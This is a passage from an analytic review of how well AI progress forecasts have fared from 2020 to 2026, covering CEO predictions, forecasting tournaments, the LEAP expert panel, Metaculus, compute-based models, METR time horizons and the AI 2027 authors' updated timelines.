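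Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful. He wrote in January 2025 that AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps such as booking a trip, "may" start working alongside employees that year and "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote "may", no outcome could strictly prove him wrong, but Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and Palazzolo and Muppidi's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* both treat the forecast as a failure.

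The strongest evidence for Altman's forecast comes from software. Cherny had stopped writing code by hand before the end of 2025, and agents were clearly changing the output of at least one company. There was little sign of this elsewhere. In a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research study described by Fortune (2026), nearly 90% of several thousand executives said that AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. That figure measures employment, not output, so it is only indirect evidence against him.

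Musk made the boldest forecast, writing in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor graded this as mostly false, but noted that it is hard to judge because AI is so much better at some things than at others. In 2025 Musk said that AI "smarter than any human at anything" might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it has not arrived. Gizmodo quotes another forecast from Amodei, for AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by the end of 2027.

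### Missed deadlines and small errors

By September 2026 the ledger listed five of its eleven forecasts as settled and four of those, by Hinton, Amodei, Altman and Musk, as missed. In October Todd was much kinder to AI company leaders, finding them only a little too optimistic. He wrote that a reader who had expected their six-month claims to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

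The two verdicts are compatible because they measure different things. The ledger asks whether the event happened by the deadline, while Todd looks at how far off the date was:

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: car without steering wheel or pedals carries passengers | 2021 | Zoox did it in September 2025 | Nearly 4 years |
| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Has not happened | 6 years so far |
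| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | 2021 or 2026 | Arguably true for some scans | Depends on the claim |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic by January 2026 | Up to 4½ months at Anthropic |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | 2025 | Arguably true in software | Disputed |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | 2025 | Has not happened | 11 months so far |

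Judging forecasts only by whether they meet their deadlines rewards people for naming distant deadlines. Suppose a company leader says that five things will happen within six months, and they happen after 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15 months. The leader scores zero out of five, although the average error is only 4.6 months. A skeptic who said that all five would happen within ten years scores five out of five, but if the skeptic expected them to take the full ten years, the average error is about nine years.

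Taylor's list has two real examples. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Another predicted that AI would score 75% by the end of that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Taylor graded both as false. The best score on the exam at the time was 37.2%. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came a little over eight months after the first deadline. In November 2026, less than eleven months after the second deadline, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2%, using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

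The ledger's low score also reflects which forecasts it includes. They are the "loudest" predictions, and those with short deadlines can be settled first. Taylor mentions a similar selection effect, that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. The ledger's single hit is listed as a prediction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the bet behind this entry, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, against 8% from his opponent, Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky's estimate was closer to the truth, but it was not a prediction that AI would win.

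Todd's rule is generous because it lets an event take up to three times as long as forecast. A six-month claim gets an extra year. Ford's five-year promise would have until 2031, and Zoox's service would count as a success.

The rule also works better for forecasts of AI's abilities than for forecasts of its effects. In 2025 one enthusiast predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. More than a year after that deadline, nothing close to this has happened, and Todd himself finds no large effect on employment so far. Employers can take years to adopt a system that already works, and company leaders who are selling such systems have little reason to mention the delay.

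## Forecasting contests and expert panels, 2021 to 2026

Company leaders' forecasts are hard to score because the leaders rarely gave probabilities or explained how to judge the outcome. Since 2021, several organizers of forecasting contests and expert panels have asked for probabilities and set the rules for judging outcomes in advance. Participants mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, but they correctly expected its effects on the whole economy to be small so far.

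### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score that any system would have reached by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. After one year, the results were:

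| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from math contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognize actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognize images that someone has altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

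The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected about 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and AI almost reached that score three years early. The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time.

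The size of the MATH error depended partly on luck. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model Google released on the day of the deadline. If Google had released it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

The contest's design may explain part of the forecasters' error. Prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety was free of those limits, and it gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

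For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd roughly tied for first, followed by the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

This ranking is tentative because Steinhardt was judging a contest he had taken part in and had only two benchmarks to go on. The tournament had not asked for 2023 scores, so he compared the superforecasters' predictions for 2024 with Metaculus forecasts for 2024 made a year later, rather than with actual results.

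His explanation for the experts' improvement is relevant to the surveys of AI researchers. A year earlier he had thought experts were even worse than the Hypermind crowd, but he based this on hallway conversations. In 2022 the experts gave formal probabilities, with a small reward for being right, and did better.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar describes four stages, in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

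On the question of whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the median forecasts were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Few people answered, so a handful of different participants could have changed the experts' figures considerably. The superforecasters were also very unsure of their 2060 date for "advanced AI", which was defined by four set tests, and gave a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

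In the teams' written summaries, those who expected AI soon extended the trend of the previous year or two, when language models had improved quickly, while those who expected it later pointed to 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. One team worried that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with results on four AI questions. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened:

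| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The four questions were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. Multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four outcomes count as a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

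The two groups were still about equally accurate overall, partly because the experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, which made them more accurate on that subject.

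Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The institute notes that these methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

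### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. Its 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public make forecasts every month. Some of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency, and the others qualified through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

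Unlike most of the surveys of AI researchers, the panel questions the same people each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that a fixed panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise and to identify who responds best to new evidence. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040. They used a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of the participants moved by one level or less in either direction.

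Most LEAP questions are about 2030 or later, but some early results are available. Todd compared the panel's forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026.

**FrontierMath** is a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI. Todd predicted that the best AI score would be 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected, and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026.

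On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The forecasts closed on December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterward. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025. However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, but between them they had solved three different problems, so AI as a whole had gained less than it appears from the scores.

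METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase expected for the rest of the year.

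Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

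Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They deserve some credit, because several company leaders had predicted otherwise. But anyone who assumed that nothing would change would also have been right, so this success is weak evidence of how well the forecasters understand AI.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and other evidence is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of forecasts for 2025 by the website AI Digest. The median forecasts were about right for most benchmarks but too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The survey covered only 2025, while the panel's largest misses came in 2026 or in forecasts for 2030. In 2026, underestimates were common even among people who follow AI closely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes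 a time-horizon forecast from mid-January that looked clearly too low by early March.

### A vote share reported as a probability

One of the panel's most quoted results was originally wrong. In its first survey, the institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute at first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance.

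But it had asked the experts what percentage of panelists would choose each version, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that this is a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. An expert who is certain that AI will progress moderately, but expects 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid", would answer 23% even though she gives rapid progress no chance. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone votes for it, and that otherwise no one will. She could also answer 23%, because that is the vote share she expects on average.

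The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The critics also objected that even the slow version assumed a lot of progress, with AI handling about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow". One of the report's authors replied that the panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow version. If informed people disagree now about whether a description fits, they may still disagree in 2030.

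### The panel's forecast of AGI

In June 2026 the institute published the panel's first forecasts of AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
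- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This leaves out manual work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost more than people. It is easier than HLMI in those three ways, but harder in that the AI has to beat an unusually good worker.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

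The figure of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it puts the panel's overall median within a few years of the 2060 estimate in the old headlines.

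The panel's estimate is also about ten years later than the 2047 estimate machine-learning researchers gave in 2023, even though the researchers were forecasting HLMI, which is mostly harder. The panel's economists and policy researchers do not seem to explain the later date. When the institute compared its groups of experts on earlier questions, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance.

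Under the question's unusual rule, AGI counts as existing if more than half of the LEAP panelists agree that it does. This rule is more flexible than a set of fixed tests and, unlike the 2022 tournament's question about Bostrom, doesn't depend on one person's opinion. Because the institute asked how likely a majority was to agree, the answers are true probabilities, unlike those to the scenario question.

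People may take years to agree that AGI has arrived, particularly if they have to consider every office job in the economy. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 and a long argument afterward should therefore give a later date. The panel's membership will also change. The institute has planned its monthly surveys only through 2028, so the forecast depends on a vote that nobody has arranged yet.

### Metaculus

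The forecasting site Metaculus has run two questions about AGI since 2020, and both use fixed tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and do well on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The harder question, about the first "general AI system", requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which judges ask "interesting and difficult questions". The system must also answer exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a model car.

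The medians have moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Most of the change in forecasts came in 2022 and 2023. A team in the 2022 tournament noted that the median forecast for general AI had just dropped by 15 years to 2042. In July 2023, The Decoder reported that the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier.

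Since then, the dates have moved back and forth. A copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows a median of September 2032 for general AI in March 2026, more than two years later than in February 2025. By July 2026, the median was November 2030. The July forecasts came before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September.

The crowd's forecast on the weaker question was also too early. In July 2023 it gave a 50% chance that such a system would be announced by January 2026, but the question was still open six months after that date. A missed median is not much evidence of poor judgment. It may also reflect the tests more than AI's abilities, because AI companies have little reason to test their best models on a 1984 video game just to resolve a forecasting question.

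The 2022 tournament defined "advanced AI" much as Metaculus defined general AI, but with the video game in place of the model car. The Metaculus crowd's median forecast was 2040, earlier than the experts' 2046 and the superforecasters' 2060, even though the Metaculus question required a robot.

### Does skill at geopolitics carry over?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range political questions, where it is often right to assume that things will stay as they are. The tournament results suggest that the same assumption made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

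EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts looked from hours to years ahead, so they reveal little about how well crowds can predict a date decades away.

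The superforecasters' disadvantage on AI may be shrinking. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Their median year for AGI was also three years earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters seem to have brought useful general skills to AI, such as giving careful probabilities and revising them as the evidence changes. In 2022 they lacked a good sense of how fast the field was moving, but they have since had four years of surprises to learn from.

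### Benchmark errors and the 2050 date

The panelists underestimated AI on FrontierMath, programming and time horizon, so their AGI date may also be too late. The size of the correction depends on whether the error is treated as a number of years or as a ratio. Todd's forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 was more than three years too late. Subtracting three or four years from the panel's AGI date of 2050 gives 2046 or 2047, which is a small change. But Todd had expected a wait of about five years, and AI came close to that score in about one. Dividing the panel's 24-year wait by five gives 2031. Nobody knows which calculation is better, or whether either is reliable.

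The error on benchmarks may not carry over in full to forecasts of AGI. Benchmark problems have answers that a computer or an expert can check, and AI companies work hard to raise their scores. The panel's definition of AGI also includes work such as managing people and negotiating contracts, where it is harder to say what a right answer is. As with HLMI, the date depends on the tasks that take AI longest to master. The 2022 tournament also showed no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Those views were about catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, but the result is a reason not to trust someone's distant forecasts just because their recent ones came true.

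The forecasters' success in forecasting GDP and employment does little to support the 2050 date. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to be on sale but doesn't require any company to use it, so AGI could exist for some time before economic statistics showed much effect.

The panel's median expert expected AI time horizons to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. The panel's median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. If that means the end of 2030, growth from 3.4 to eight hours would mean doubling about every 39 months. Together, these medians imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026, though they come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held both views.

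A slowdown is possible, but the experts had little evidence of one when they answered. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, the reasoning behind the later AGI dates will look much weaker. If it takes until 2030, the panel will have been right to expect a slowdown, and its AGI date will deserve more trust than its benchmark forecasts alone would justify.

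## Forecasts from computing power and task length, 2020 to 2026

Some forecasters extend trends in computing power and, since 2025, in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They estimate when these trends will reach the level that advanced AI seems to need, whereas surveys and panels ask people when AI will reach some level of ability. In November 2026, the best-known group using trends this way forecast that AI would probably outperform the best human researchers during 2027.

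### Cotra's compute model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. She meant AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when an affordable computer would match the brain's speed. Cotra asked how much training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, it would take to produce such an AI. Her model has three steps:

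1. Estimate the training compute needed with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows the right figure, so the answer is a probability distribution. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, which was Cotra's low estimate. Her high estimate was 10⁴¹, for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She put most of the probability in between, based largely on how much data a neural network comparable to the brain might need.
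2. Forecast how much compute a developer could afford in each year, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms.
3. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

Here is a simplified calculation for 2040. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this sum would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. She also assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. If a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, a developer in 2040 could afford

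$181 billion × 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar = 4.6 × 10³⁰ operations.

Better algorithms need fewer operations to achieve the same result. If they halve the compute needed every two and a half years from 2020, the 2040 compute budget would be equivalent to 1.2 × 10³³ operations with 2020 methods, 256 times the actual number.

An invented bell curve for the required amount of computing, on a scale of powers of ten, can illustrate the calculation. It is centered on 10³⁶ and has a standard deviation of four powers of ten. The 2040 budget is 2.9 powers of ten below the center, and 23% of the curve lies below that budget, which gives a 23% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The same calculation gives 49% by 2050.

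Cotra's full model had a median of about 2050. In August 2022, she moved her own median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that training on short tasks such as coding might produce such AI with less compute.

In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project judges that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record, especially the early ones by Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But progress has been faster than the later models assumed. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's help with AI research, and his version put AGI in 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

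Much of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months, while Cotra had assumed it would halve every two to three years. If it halved every eight months from 2020 to 2040, the 23% in the example would become 82%.

The estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires is still untested. In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that we can learn little from brains and evolution about how much compute a machine that works differently needs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now considers AI's measured performance a better guide than comparisons with the brain.

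### METR's time horizon

The group built its December 2025 model around METR's time horizon, a measure from March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR collects self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can grade. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

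Each AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and b = 1 should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

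A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually works through several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimated doubling time has fallen since March 2025:

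| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, revised tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026, revised tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026, harder tasks | Leading public models | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

METR's choice of years does not fully explain the change. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, the longest horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it much higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

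The choice of tasks also affects the result. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set of 170 tasks and 131 days with a new set of 228. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the others.

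Two outside analyses tested the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on METR's graph, which matters when extending the trend.

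Even close followers of the trend have struggled to predict it. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a record task length of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), this seemed much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. However, METR's 95% range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the leading models had passed 24 hours, though on a harder set of tasks.

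### From task length to automated research

The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast needs the current horizon, its doubling time and a guess at the horizon an automated coder would have.

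In April 2026 the record time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 1.5 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the record has to double log₂(2,000/1.5) = 10.4 times. With a doubling time of four months, that takes three and a half years, until late 2029. If it needs three working years and the doubling time is 5.5 months, that takes five and a half years, until late 2031.

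The full model adjusts this calculation in three ways. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring the date forward. Doublings may also get easier as tasks get longer. The group argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach.

The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make all of a company's human researchers unnecessary. Besides coding, it needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but the experiments still need chips. The model bases its estimate of how fast AI will gain research taste on how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to expert human level on other measures.

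### How the group's dates moved

The model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone, at the end of 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, suspected that the model had missed something and gave 2030. Later forecasts by Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, were for an automated coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
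|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December 2025, the group rebuilt its model, and its date for a superhuman coder moved three to five years later. In the comparison that gave five years, two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The old model had treated software improvements as if they never got harder to find, and part of it contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and new estimates for the time-horizon trend each added about a year. The group attributed more of the delay to these corrections than to disappointing progress in AI.

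**April 2026.** New models had continued the fast trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered his from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

**August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts from AI revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second of these, which had become their favorite method, they assumed that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The wait is then

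5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The authors also made clear that their dates assumed companies would go as fast as technically possible.

The least reliable input is the current speed-up. The formula gives May 2029 if the speed-up is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, but such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A later experiment found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR (2026) considers too low because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

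**November 2026.** METR reported that AI was substantially speeding up progress at Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

They took METR's findings to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding 96% of the simulations made the February 2027 forecast depend heavily on one new number, and they had reached no firm conclusion about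 why the model had been wrong.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also checks its scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, use a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI's took six months, until October. Measured by time, the actual pace was about 0.33 times the scenario's.

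Other predictions did better. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The grade for the time horizon forecast depended on which curve was treated as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a curve the group had published with an error in it.

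In February 2026, the overall result was about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary analysis of data up to July raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which is months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029.

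The total also depends on how the group combines the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. A scenario can also be on pace in revenue while falling behind in AI's contribution to research, which matters most for its conclusion. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this contribution was behind in February, but by November calculated that it was five months ahead.

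### Is AI speeding up AI research?

That reversal rests on METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

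The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

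Doubling overall progress requires more than doubling researchers' speed, because progress also depends on chips. Forecasters disagree about how much more:

- In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code. If coding was half of their work, their research output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. By a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, overall progress would then be 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times as fast. Reaching 2 would take researchers who were 3.5 times as productive.
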